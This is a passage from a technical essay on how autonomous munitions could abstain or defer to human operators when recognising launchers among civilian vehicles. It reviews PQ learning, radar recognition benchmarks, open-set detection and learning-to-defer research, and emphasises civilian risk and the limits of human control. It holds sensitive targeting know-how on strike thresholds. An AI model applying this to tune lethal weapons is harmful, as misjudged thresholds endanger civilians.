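This suits military practice quite well. A drone films the district, the software runs its test, and commanders launch the munitions only if the district passes. They decide before any weapon is in the air, so no munition ends up abstaining on everything while its fuel runs out.

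The disadvantage is that the test passes or fails a whole district at once. A market full of unfamiliar farm vehicles could keep the munitions on the ground even if the rest of the district looked just like the calibration data, whereas PQ learning might reject only the farm vehicles. The test also offers no protection against a vehicle that arrives after the district has passed.

### Stopping partway through a flight

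So far, each picture has been a separate case. A munition in flight makes a series of decisions, such as whether to turn, descend or take another look, and each one affects what it sees next. Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to this situation. Their learner has recordings of the situations an expert encountered in the training environment and the actions the expert took. From the new environment, it has only the situations the same expert encountered.

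The algorithm returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action, and a rule for when to stop. The policy must rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, the total penalty it accumulates before stopping must be close to what the expert would have accumulated over the same stretch.

The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with a policy that matches all the recorded actions. It then picks a small group of other policies, called validators, that also match those actions. It uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that would disagree in time. The system acts as long as every validator would take the same action, and it stops at the first disagreement.

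Applying Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but the number of recorded flights needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole flight up to the current moment. For policies that don't choose at random, the limits on stopping and on extra cost both shrink roughly with the square root of the number of recorded flights. These limits don't depend on the number of steps, as long as the total cost of a flight is limited and the same model chooses the action at every step.

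The trial used a policy trained to land a simulated spacecraft without wind, and then added wind. It used three validators and 30 recorded flights from each environment. With a suitable threshold, the system rarely stopped in still air and reliably stopped in wind. The validators were chosen by a shortcut instead of the method in the proofs, so the trial is better evidence for the general idea than for the theorem.

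The recordings would be hard to get for a munition, because the army would need an expert to fly many missions in the new district, finding launchers and deciding when to attack, before the autonomous weapon could have a guarantee there. An army that can already fly such missions with human pilots has less need of the weapon. An extension allows different experts in the two environments, but only if some available policy closely imitates both.

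Stopping is also harder for a munition than for a car, which can pull over. The basic guarantee ignores anything that happens after the stop, when the munition is still airborne and armed. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a second version, in which the expert takes over and the guarantee covers the whole flight. This version also limits the harm from a policy that hands over too late for the expert to recover. But the expert needs a working radio link to take over, and without one the guarantee doesn't cover what the munition does after it stops.

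As before, how often the system stops in the new environment depends on the total-variation distance, here between the expert's paths through the two environments. An additional term accounts for the policy's own actions, which can take the munition off the expert's path before the validators trigger a stop.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar objects

No training procedure can produce a detector that is trained once on ordinary vehicles, never updated, and still able to recognise unfamiliar objects in every possible world. An army therefore cannot assume that such a detector would avoid these problems.

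To see why, suppose a trillion possible pictures are split at random, half ordinary and half strange. A detector trained on a million of the ordinary ones has no information about which of the remaining pictures are ordinary, so it can do no better than guess and will be right about half the time. This is the average over all possible splits, so every training procedure must do at least that badly for some splits.

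Detectors often work in practice because real pictures are not random, and one lorry looks much like another. But they work only if strange objects look different in ways the detector measures, and, as with the tractors, we can't tell from the training data whether they will. PQ learning avoids the argument only by using pictures from the new conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an earlier result that learning under covariate shift is intractable in the worst case without strong assumptions, and they get around it by letting the system abstain.

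Detecting deliberate alterations is hard for another reason. A known argument shows that noticing that somebody has altered a picture is, in principle, not much easier than labeling the altered picture correctly.

Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels every unaltered picture, and either correctly labels or rejects any picture altered by up to some amount r. One can then build a recogniser that never rejects and correctly labels every picture altered by up to r/2. Given such a picture, the recogniser searches all the pictures within r/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and gives the system's label for that one. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within r/2 and the system accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within r of the original, so the system's label for it must be right.

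The search could take longer than the age of the universe, so nobody would build a recogniser this way. The argument shows that a detector of that quality can exist only if a recogniser that resists alterations half as large also exists. A supplier who claims to have solved detection while admitting that robust recognition is unsolved is therefore making a surprising claim, and such claims have a poor record. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten proposed detectors in 2017 and got past all of them.

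The argument applies to a system that judges each picture by itself and is right about every altered picture, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for PQ learning. Rejectron decides what to accept only after seeing the whole batch, and PQ learning allows a small share of errors. A munition that has to judge the next vehicle alone, with no recent pictures from the district, is in the situation the argument describes.

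## How abstention has performed on unfamiliar data

Each guarantee so far assumes that something stays the same when conditions change. Experiments can show what happens when a model with an ordinary threshold is used on data unlike its training data and nobody checks such an assumption. In most published tests, abstaining prevents a much smaller share of errors than it did on familiar data.

### Toy data, damaged photographs and a second hospital

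Rabanser and Papernot, whose breakdown of the selective classification gap includes a term for distribution shift, began with a toy problem called two moons. The model has to identify which of two interlocking crescents a point on a plane belongs to. They trained on the usual crescents, then moved the test points but kept their original labels. A shear slid each point sideways by 1.25 times its height, a rotation turned all the points by 30 degrees, and a translation moved them one unit to the right and half a unit down.

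A model like this usually gives higher confidence scores to points further from the boundary between the classes. Moving the test points puts some of them far across the boundary, on the other crescent's side, where the model mislabels them with high confidence.

To test more realistic shifts, Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10C, which adds 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection collection whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. As the shifts grew, accuracy among the answered cases fell further below that of an ideal selective classifier. They conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs and that the models become "over-confidently wrong".

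Part of that growth comes from the fall in accuracy itself. The ideal classifier in this comparison makes as many mistakes as the real one but ranks them all last. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of cases, its scores rank them at random, and it answers half of them. It will be right on about 90 per cent of those, 10 points below the ideal. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 60 per cent, random ranking leaves it 40 points below. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the scores rank cases worse than before. The distinction hardly matters for a lorry driver's safety, because either way more of the mistakes end up above the threshold.

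Researchers knew about the problem well before these tests. Rabanser and Papernot cite Snoek, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) as evidence that many uncertainty measures become less reliable when the data differ from the training data.

### Ensembles and larger models

Rabanser and Papernot ran a second check on their finding that averaging five networks narrows the gap most. They trained a small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether its answer was wrong. If the small network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's confidence score does, the features contain information about mistakes that the score leaves out. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models, the small network did better than the score for every method except the five-network ensemble.

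That is encouraging for a munition that has to tell vehicles apart, but these comparisons used test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. Five networks trained on the same summer photographs could all misidentify a snow-covered lorry in the same way, and their average confidence score would then stay high.

Making a pretrained model larger also helped somewhat. Rabanser and Papernot measured the total gap over all levels of coverage for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters reduced the gap from 0.114 to 0.091 on one set of questions and from 0.107 to 0.082 on another. Question difficulty mattered far more. On the second set, the smaller model had a gap of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that pretraining, though often useful, sometimes makes selective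 classification worse. These experiments did not test a large model under shift, but the radar image experiment described below does.

### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quoted Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, on a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

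At least three things changed between the two sets of data: the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. The account doesn't separate their effects. It also omits how many images the test used, what kind of sensors they came from, and what counted as a right answer when several missiles were in view.

The story doesn't quite prove that a confidence threshold would have failed, though people tend to read it that way. Suppose 90 per cent was the program's average confidence. It might have scored its right answers at 0.99 and its wrong ones at 0.87, which averages 0.90 when a quarter of the answers are right. A threshold of 0.95 would then have removed every error. Or it might have scored everything at 0.90, in which case no threshold would have helped. The story doesn't give enough detail to tell which. Either way, engineers who had only the oblique data could not have known where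 to set the threshold.

According to Defense One, such gaps in the data are hard to fill. Car companies can film pedestrians from any angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Researchers therefore increasingly train models on artificial pictures, which adds another difference between training and use.

### Angle and background in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received from different positions into a picture of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. Much of the published research on recognising military vehicles uses it because the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA released a public set of such pictures, called MSTAR, in the 1990s. MSTAR covers ten vehicle types. A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 civilian models, including cars, buses and 15 kinds of lorry. The paper that introduced it, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), argues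 that good results under MSTAR's ideal conditions can't show that the recognition problem is solved.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used the newer set to test the effect of viewing angle alone, which the Air Force test had changed along with other conditions. Shaya trained a standard image network on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 15 degrees from the horizontal. The network named the right vehicle model 88 per cent of the time at that angle. On the same 40 models, its accuracy fell to 55 per cent at 30 degrees, 41 per cent at 45 and 22 per cent at 60. The tasks differ too much to compare the last figure with Simpson's similar one.

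Adding more training angles didn't help when the total number of training pictures stayed the same. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, and one trained at 30 and 60 scored 71.3. Performance depended on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. A munition that detects a vehicle from far off and then dives on it passes through many angles in one attack, so it needs training pictures from all of them.

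Shaya also tested how much of the network's accuracy came from the vehicle itself. He blanked out the middle of each MSTAR picture, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground, and the network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On the newer set, accuracy without the vehicle visible was 63 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

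This shortcut fails as soon as the ground changes. Shaya trained a network on vehicles photographed on sandstone and bare soil and tested it in a factory area, a town and a wood:

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better when the background was completely hidden, but even then it was wrong on more than two-thirds of the pictures.

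SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem. It was right on 16.8 per cent of whole pictures in the new scenes. In the familiar scenes it scored about the same as the standard network on whole pictures but 4 points higher when the vehicle was missing, which suggests that it relied more on the background. An army that compared only the two networks' ordinary test scores would not notice this difference. The ranking may not be reliable, because Shaya used only one such model and one way of training it, and the dataset's original benchmark ranked the two networks in the opposite order after a change of scene.

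These results measure accuracy and do not show how well the network could have abstained. Shaya writes of "confident" misidentifications, but the experiments did not measure confidence, and the network had to name one of the 40 models every time. In principle, a network that is right on 22.8 per cent of pictures could answer only those and make no mistakes, if its scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The tests on damaged photographs give little reason to expect a ranking close to that.

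### Tests with vehicle types withheld

Researchers test abstention on unfamiliar vehicles directly by training a recogniser on some vehicle types and checking whether it rejects the others. They call this open-set recognition. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it as sorting familiar objects into known classes while also rejecting unfamiliar ones.

Lee and Kim (2024) did this with MSTAR in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*. Their detector compares a new picture's internal features with those of each known type and rejects the picture if it differs too much from all of them. They set the threshold from the training pictures alone, as an army would have to. They also report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen known vehicle as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown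 one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The table gives the results for one version of their method, with about a quarter of the available training pictures:

| Types withheld from training | AUROC | Known vehicles handled correctly | Unknown vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.81 | 74% | 18% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.62 | 69% | 48% |
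| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.84 | 83% | 31% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.87 | 82% | 17% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BRDM-2 | 0.93 | 95% | 29% |

The first two rows use the same ten vehicles with the known and unknown halves swapped. The detector accepted 308 of 1,677 pictures of unknown vehicles in one case and 881 of 1,825 in the other. An ordinary confidence score, the highest class score, had the same weakness. Lee and Kim found that it separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well with one half withheld and much less well with the other. The best threshold was nearly the same in both cases, so engineers could not have detected the problem from it. Lee and Kim point out that nobody on a battlefield can retune the threshold for each new kind of unknown vehicle.

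The amount of training data made an even larger difference. With the first row's five types withheld, the detector accepted 13 per cent of the unknown vehicles when trained on all 1,784 pictures of the other types, and 92 per cent when trained on only 90. An army may well have 90 pictures or fewer of a launcher that the enemy introduced last year.

An accepted vehicle has passed the check that was supposed to reject it, although the recogniser might still label it a lorry rather than a target.

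### How far the tests are from combat

The withheld vehicles resemble the known ones, but other tests use easier unknowns. The outliers in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) include 7,200 images of pure random noise, and a detector that rejects noise may still accept a picture of a tractor. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) compared several kinds of unknown picture, including three of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, chosen at random each time and withheld from training. For models trained with examples of outliers, the withheld vehicles were the hardest unknowns to detect, although detecting them became considerably easier with more training pictures of the known types.

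Even the harder tests favour the detector. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that MSTAR, a key benchmark for three decades, centres each military vehicle in its picture. Shaya quotes the creators of the newer set as saying that all the vehicles stood in a single grass field. In Lee and Kim's test, the viewing angle differed by only about two degrees between training and testing.

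The background shortcut may inflate these results further. If the patch of ground around each MSTAR vehicle helps to identify it, a detector may reject a withheld vehicle partly because that patch is unfamiliar. The detector would lose this clue in a real district, where a launcher and a tractor can stand in the same field. Nobody seems to have checked how much of the rejection in these tests comes from the vehicle itself, although blanking out parts of the pictures, as Shaya did, would show this.

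### Why average detection scores mislead

In the last row of the table, the detector had the highest AUROC, 0.93, yet accepted 29 per cent of the unknown vehicles. In the first row, the AUROC was only 0.81, but the detector accepted 18 per cent. The same rule for setting the threshold produced a laxer detector in the last row, which also accepted more of the known vehicles. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't measure performance at the one the weapon uses.

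A weapon needs a threshold at the extreme end of the range, where almost no unfamiliar vehicle passes, and a good average can hide a very bad result there. Compare two invented detectors:

- Detector A ranks 98 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles below every launcher, but it ranks the other 2 per cent above every launcher. Its AUROC is 0.98.
- Detector B ranks 80 per cent of launchers above every unfamiliar vehicle and can't tell the other 20 per cent from unfamiliar vehicles at all. Its AUROC is 0.90.

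An army choosing by AUROC would pick detector A, but any threshold low enough for it to strike even one launcher would also make it strike 2 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles. In a district with 5 launchers and 500 unfamiliar farm vehicles, the munition would hit ten farm vehicles and at most five launchers. With detector B, the army can set the threshold just above the highest-ranked unfamiliar vehicle, and the munition will hit four of the five launchers and nothing else.

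Researchers also often report FPR95, which usually means the share of unknown objects that a detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of the known ones. It was 53 and 93 per cent in Lee and Kim's first two rows. FPR95 at least refers to a definite threshold, but it is the wrong one for a weapon. An army might accept a munition that misses six launchers in ten if that kept it from attacking tractors, so it would want to know how many launchers the munition still strikes when it attacks at most one unfamiliar vehicle in a thousand.

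The summary scores for selective classifiers have similar problems. One averages accuracy over all levels of coverage, including those at which a munition would strike nearly everything it saw. According to Rabanser and Papernot, this score favours models that were already accurate without abstaining. AUROC, the obvious replacement, can rank two systems in the opposite order. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) observes that most open-set research tries to improve recognition or detection. It instead estimates how reliable a fixed system's decisions are, which is closer to what an army needs to know.

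No existing radar dataset could support a figure of one in a thousand. The 1,677 unknown pictures in Lee and Kim's first row show only five types of vehicle, and pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. Suppose a detector had rejected all five types perfectly, and the five were a random sample of the types it might meet. By the binomial calculation used earlier for strikes, the army could then say with 95 per cent confidence only that the detector would fail to reject fewer than 45 per cent of vehicle types. Testing forty types would lower that limit to about 7 per cent, and reaching 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 types.

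### Rare vehicles

Abstention can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Citing Jones and colleagues (2021), Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may abstain disproportionately on some groups' cases and so widen disparities. They cite the same work for the finding that strong data augmentation (altering training pictures to add variety) can make selective classification worse for some minority classes.

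A stricter threshold can lower accuracy in one group, as with the lorries carrying pipes, when the model's wrong answers in that group score higher than its right ones. The threshold then removes mostly right answers. Overall accuracy still improves if the group is small and the threshold works well for everyone else.

With a weapon, a stricter strike threshold can't put anyone in more danger than a laxer one, because it only removes strikes, but it may protect some drivers much less than others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lorries are water tankers, whose long round tanks look like launch tubes. At a low threshold, the munition would strike 200 ordinary lorries and 20 tankers, and at a high one, 10 ordinary lorries and 18 tankers. Wrongful strikes fall from 220 to 28, but while an ordinary driver's risk drops from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a tanker driver's drops only from 20 per cent to 18.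 An army that looks only at the total might send the munition to districts where it would previously have thought it too dangerous to use, some of which may depend on water tankers.

Better data on common vehicles can also make recognition of rare ones worse. Shaya divided the 40 civilian models into groups of ten and left each group in turn without any pictures from the test angle, while the other 30 models had half their pictures from that angle. Every model had 230 pictures, so the only thing that changed for the ten was what the network had learned about the others.

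Networks trained on pictures taken at 15 degrees and tested at 45 identified the missing models with 41 per cent accuracy when the training set had no pictures of any model from the test angle. Accuracy fell to 29 per cent when the training set included pictures of the other 30 models from that angle. At a test angle of 60 degrees, the same change lowered accuracy from 22 to 9 per cent, and to under 3 per cent in one group of ten. The network identified 89.5 per cent of the 60-degree pictures of missing models as one of the 30 others. Shaya suggests that it had learned to treat the look of the angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30.

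An army will make sure it has pictures of launchers from every angle, because it wants to find launchers. The vehicles missing from its collection will mostly be civilian, and rarer ones are more likely to be missing. But the network was right on 69 per cent of the models it did have pictures of at 60 degrees, so it would seem fairly competent to a user.

Shaya proposes a simple safeguard based on the angle of the picture, which the system always has. The system would compare that angle with the closest one among the training pictures of each candidate model and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large. This is appealing because it doesn't depend on the network's confidence, and it would probably have flagged the Air Force's near-vertical pictures.

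It is less clear that this check would protect the rare vehicles. If the system checks only the model that the network names, it will miss most of these errors, since the network gave 89.5 per cent of the missing vehicles the name of a model that had pictures from exactly the same angle. If it checks every model that the vehicle might be, one tanker with too few pictures from one angle is enough to make it refer every picture from that angle. Neither version helps with a vehicle that nobody has photographed.

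### What no public test has measured

No public test seems to have measured how often a recogniser with a realistic strike threshold would accept an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as a military target. Lee and Kim measured rejection, but every unknown vehicle came from the same small collection as the known ones. Shaya used 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene but didn't let the network abstain. Testing a recogniser trained on MSTAR with Shaya's civilian images would not fill this gap, because it could reject them easily due to the different radar and ground rather than the vehicles. A fair test would use images of launchers and civilian vehicles taken with the weapon's own sensor on the same ground, and would keep some civilian types and some places out of training.

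There also seem to be no published figures for acceptance rates as low as one in a thousand, for a munition that looks at a vehicle several times before deciding, or for an enemy who has studied the recogniser and disguises vehicles to fool it. Armed forces and manufacturers may have run such tests and kept the results secret.

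## Learning to defer to a human operator

Recognisers do worst on vehicles unlike those in their training data, so an army may want a person to decide about such vehicles. Under Chow's rule, the launcher-hunting munition could refer a vehicle to its operator at a fixed penalty of 0.2, regardless of the operator's skill or the picture's difficulty. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of how often the operator would be right about that kind of picture. The munition refers the vehicle if the operator is more likely to be right than the recogniser. Otherwise it uses the recogniser's answer, even when the recogniser's confidence is very low.

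### From a fixed penalty to a model of the operator

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed and named learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. They imagine a model that detects melanoma and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so a system with an ordinary reject option would pass those on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should pass cases on more readily than it would based on its own uncertainty alone.

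Learning to defer differs from the reject option in one term of the training loss. For each rejected case, the reject option adds a constant, while Madras and colleagues add the loss from the doctor's actual decision. They prove that the two methods coincide when the doctor's loss is the same on every case, for example because the doctor is never wrong. Using a fixed penalty of 0.2 for the munition therefore meant assuming that the operator handles every picture equally well.

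To build a system that defers to a human operator, engineers can take an existing recogniser and set two thresholds on its score, so that it defers when the score falls between them. Or they can train a network with a separate output for deferral, which can depend on the picture as well as the score. The second design suits an operator whose skill varies with the kind of picture. For an operator who reads daylight pictures well and infrared pictures badly, the network can defer on a daylight picture but not on an infrared one, even if both score 0.6.

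Real records of people's decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased against one group, and some erratic. Deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the decision-maker was biased or erratic. But each simulated decision-maker behaved the same way in use as in training.

### The optimal rule and a loss that leads to it

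Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated the best possible rule and found a practical way to train a network towards it. Their system has a classifier, which picks a label, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. If every error counts as 1, the system's loss is the classifier's error rate on the cases it keeps plus the expert's error rate on the cases it hands over, each weighted by its share of all cases. The rule that minimises this is:

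- the classifier picks the most probable label;
- the system defers if the expert's probability of being right on this input is at least as high as the probability of that label.

Training a network directly on this loss is difficult because error counts jump from 0 to 1, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Engineers instead use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with enough data and a flexible enough network, produces the optimal rule. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss that Madras and colleagues used was not consistent.

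Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. For the munition, the network would divide a total of 1 among three shares, q(launcher), q(lorry) and q(defer). The loss on one training picture is

−log q(true label) − [1 if the operator was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

The first term shrinks as the true label's share grows, so it always pushes that share up. The second term pushes up the share for "defer", but only on pictures that the operator labelled correctly. On those pictures the two terms work against each other, because the shares must add up to 1. On the rest, the second term is zero and the network learns only the label.

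An example shows that this gives the right answer. If 90 per cent of a large group of similar-looking pictures show launchers, and the operator was right about 95 per cent of the group, the loss is lowest when the three shares are in the ratio 0.9 : 0.1 : 0.95, or about 46, 5 and 49 per cent. "Defer" has the largest share, so the munition passes the case to the operator. If the operator had been right about only 70 per cent, the shares would be 53, 6 and 41 per cent, and the munition would keep the case.

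Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets a network that is too small to learn everything concentrate on the pictures that the operator gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier can learn the smaller group but not both. If it is trained alone, it tries to fit both and probably succeeds with neither, whereas joint training lets it learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag also add a weight, α, which strengthens this division of labour by reducing the first term on pictures the expert got right.

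Such specialisation is risky for a weapon. Suppose the operator is excellent at recognising vehicles in towns, so the recogniser learns mainly from vehicles in woodland. If the radio link then fails over a town, the munition must rely on a recogniser that never properly learned to identify vehicles there. An army that expects jamming might prefer to train the recogniser to perform as well as it can alone and add the deferral rule afterwards, although the operator and recogniser together would then be somewhat less accurate when the link works.

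### Estimating how often the operator is right

The optimal rule only compares two probabilities. An army that wants to weigh the harm from different errors, or tell a commander how far to trust the operators, also needs the operator's probability of being correct. Mozannar and Sontag's network allows this to be estimated by dividing the share for "defer" by one minus that share. In the example above, the share was 0.487, and 0.487/0.513 recovers the operator's probability of 0.95.

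Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found a flaw in this. The network can give "defer" a share above one half, and a share of 0.6 produces an estimate of 1.5, or a 150 per cent chance that the expert is right. They trained such a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 for 3,940 of the 10,000 test pictures. Rounding those estimates down to 1 didn't solve the problem, because they then implied that handing over those pictures carried no risk. After the rounding, the estimates were still off by 7.58 percentage points on average.

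Their remedy replaces the three competing shares with separate yes-or-no questions. For the munition, these would be whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether it is a lorry, and whether the operator would be right about it. The network produces an output g for each question, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss on a training picture is the sum of the penalties for each question, and a penalty is larger the more strongly the network favoured the wrong answer. The estimated probability that the operator is right can no longer exceed 1, and the average error in the CIFAR-10 test fell to 3.01 points. The new loss is also consistent, and in tests on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions the system was at least about as accurate as the older one.

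Verma and Nalisnick corrected the estimate of the expert's reliability, but found no fault in the older optimal rule or in the proof that the older loss leads to it. Their estimate still describes the expert who labelled the training pictures, under that person's working conditions.

### When the operator does worse in combat

Suppose the recogniser is 90 per cent sure about a vehicle, and its confidence is accurate. The munition defers because the operator correctly identified 95 per cent of such vehicles in training exercises. But in combat, after fourteen hours on shift and with a few seconds per picture, the operator is right only 70 per cent of the time. Over a hundred such vehicles, the operator makes 30 mistakes, when the army expected 5 and the munition alone would have made about 10. Deferral therefore triples the number of errors, even though the rule works as designed.

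The munition cannot detect a change in the operator's accuracy during flight. It compares the recogniser's score with a stored estimate of that accuracy, and it receives no feedback on which of the operator's answers were wrong. Researchers have begun to study this problem, for example in the 2026 paper *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Expert drift is a second distribution shift, in addition to the shift in the vehicles, and both are likely at the start of a war.

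Counting errors alike hides some of the harm. With the costs used earlier, a wrongful strike costs 99, a missed launcher costs 1, and each referral costs 0.2 for time and fuel. Assume that the operator errs equally often on launchers and lorries. The expected losses are then:

| Probability of a launcher | Best the munition can do alone | Refer to an operator who is right 95% of the time | Refer to an operator who is right 70% of the time |
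|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 (fly on) | 2.21 | 12.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (fly on) | 0.74 | 3.44 |
| 0.995 | 0.495 (strike) | 0.27 | 0.65 |

At 0.9, referring the vehicle to the operator from the exercises improves the result, but referring it to the tired operator makes it almost four times worse. In the first row, at 0.6, referral looked best with a fixed penalty. Once the calculation includes the operator's mistakes, flying on is better even when the operator is right 95 per cent of the time. Four in ten of these vehicles are lorries, and an operator who wrongly approves one lorry in twenty does more harm than the munition does by ignoring every vehicle. Under the accuracy rule, the munition would still refer this vehicle, because the operator's accuracy is 95 per cent and its own is 60 per cent.

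An operator who refuses whenever the picture is unclear will make less serious mistakes than those assumed in the table. The army therefore needs two figures for each operator: the share of lorries wrongly approved and the share of launchers wrongly refused. Both should come from exercises with jamming, fatigue and realistic numbers of vehicles, and from the pictures that the munition would actually defer, because an overall score of 95 per cent can include many easy pictures.

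### Accuracy and human control

The optimal rule leaves a case to the machine whenever the machine is more likely than the operator to be right. If the recogniser gives a vehicle a 0.6 probability of being a launcher, and operators label such pictures correctly 55 per cent of the time, the machine keeps the case. The rule counts all errors alike, so it labels the vehicle a launcher, and a munition acting on that label would attack a vehicle that has a four in ten chance of being a lorry. In this basic form, the rule requires an answer from either the machine or the operator in every case, so neither can abstain. To make the munition hold fire, an army would have to weight a wrongful attack more heavily than a missed launcher, or add a separate strike threshold.

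Better recognisers also leave fewer decisions to people. If the recogniser becomes more accurate than the operator on every kind of picture, the munition never defers, and this counts as success by the method's standard. So learning to defer can't by itself secure human control over strikes. An army or government that wants a person to decide has to require it separately, regardless of accuracy.

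*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, distinguishes human oversight from learning to defer. Under human oversight, the machine answers every case and a person accepts or rejects each answer. In systems that defer, each case goes to either the person or the machine, which then decides alone. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for every strike belongs to the first type. A munition that strikes by itself at 0.999 confidence but refers vehicles at 0.9 to an operator belongs to the second. No person examines that munition's strikes when its recogniser is confident but wrong, and unfamiliar vehicles cause many of these errors.

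Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra penalty for consulting the expert, which may vary from case to case. An army could set it below zero to make the munition defer to its operator more often. But this would only shift the comparison between recogniser and operator, so the munition would still decide a case without the operator when its recogniser was confident enough.

### Operators with limited time

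The basic theory assumes that the operator is always available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that people can review only so many cases, so the penalty for deferring depends on how busy they are at the time. It also describes an earlier benchmark that assumed immediate review for every case the system let through.

Queueing for an operator can cause long delays. Suppose one operator needs 30 seconds per picture on average, and so can answer 120 requests an hour. Twenty munitions each send five requests an hour at random moments, or 100 in all. Under the standard formula for such a queue, the average time from request to answer is 1/(120 − 100) of an hour, or three minutes. Adding three munitions, a 15 per cent increase, raises the load to 115 requests an hour and quadruples the average time to 1/5 of an hour, or twelve minutes.

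Distribution shift makes this worse because it affects all the munitions at once. If snow falls overnight and every recogniser's confidence falls, each munition may send ten requests an hour instead of five. Twenty munitions then send 200 an hour, and the queue grows without limit. So the operator is likely to be least available when the munitions defer most often.

Fatigue has a similar effect on accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's expected accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already handled. The system learns a policy that considers both the new case and the workload so far. The policy aims to make as many correct decisions as possible while keeping the person's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. For a munition, this could mean referring fewer pictures to the operator early in a shift to leave room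 for harder ones later.

The lower limit guarantees people some share of the decisions even if the machine is more accurate, which the optimal rule does not. But the system still selects which cases people decide, so it could meet the limit by sending them easy ones, such as pictures of obvious lorries.

A system could also learn about its operators while it is in use. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most earlier work learned people's abilities from past data or ignored limits on their time. The paper proposes learning online what each person is good at while respecting their long-run capacity. This would be a natural way to handle expert drift if the system received the true labels. A hospital may get the true label from a biopsy some weeks later, but the munitions get such feedback only on vehicles they strike, so the army would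 learn little about wrongful refusals.

Operators also change shifts, so a case may go to someone whose decisions weren't used to train the system. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes and a model trained on some people's decisions may also fit others. Medical data offer a little support for this.

### Deferral in medical imaging

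Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's opinion or a clinician's. It works even with models that nobody is allowed to alter, because it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. It estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. It then marks the ranges of scores in which the clinicians do better, and defers to the clinician whenever a new score falls in one of them. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't create a range by accident.

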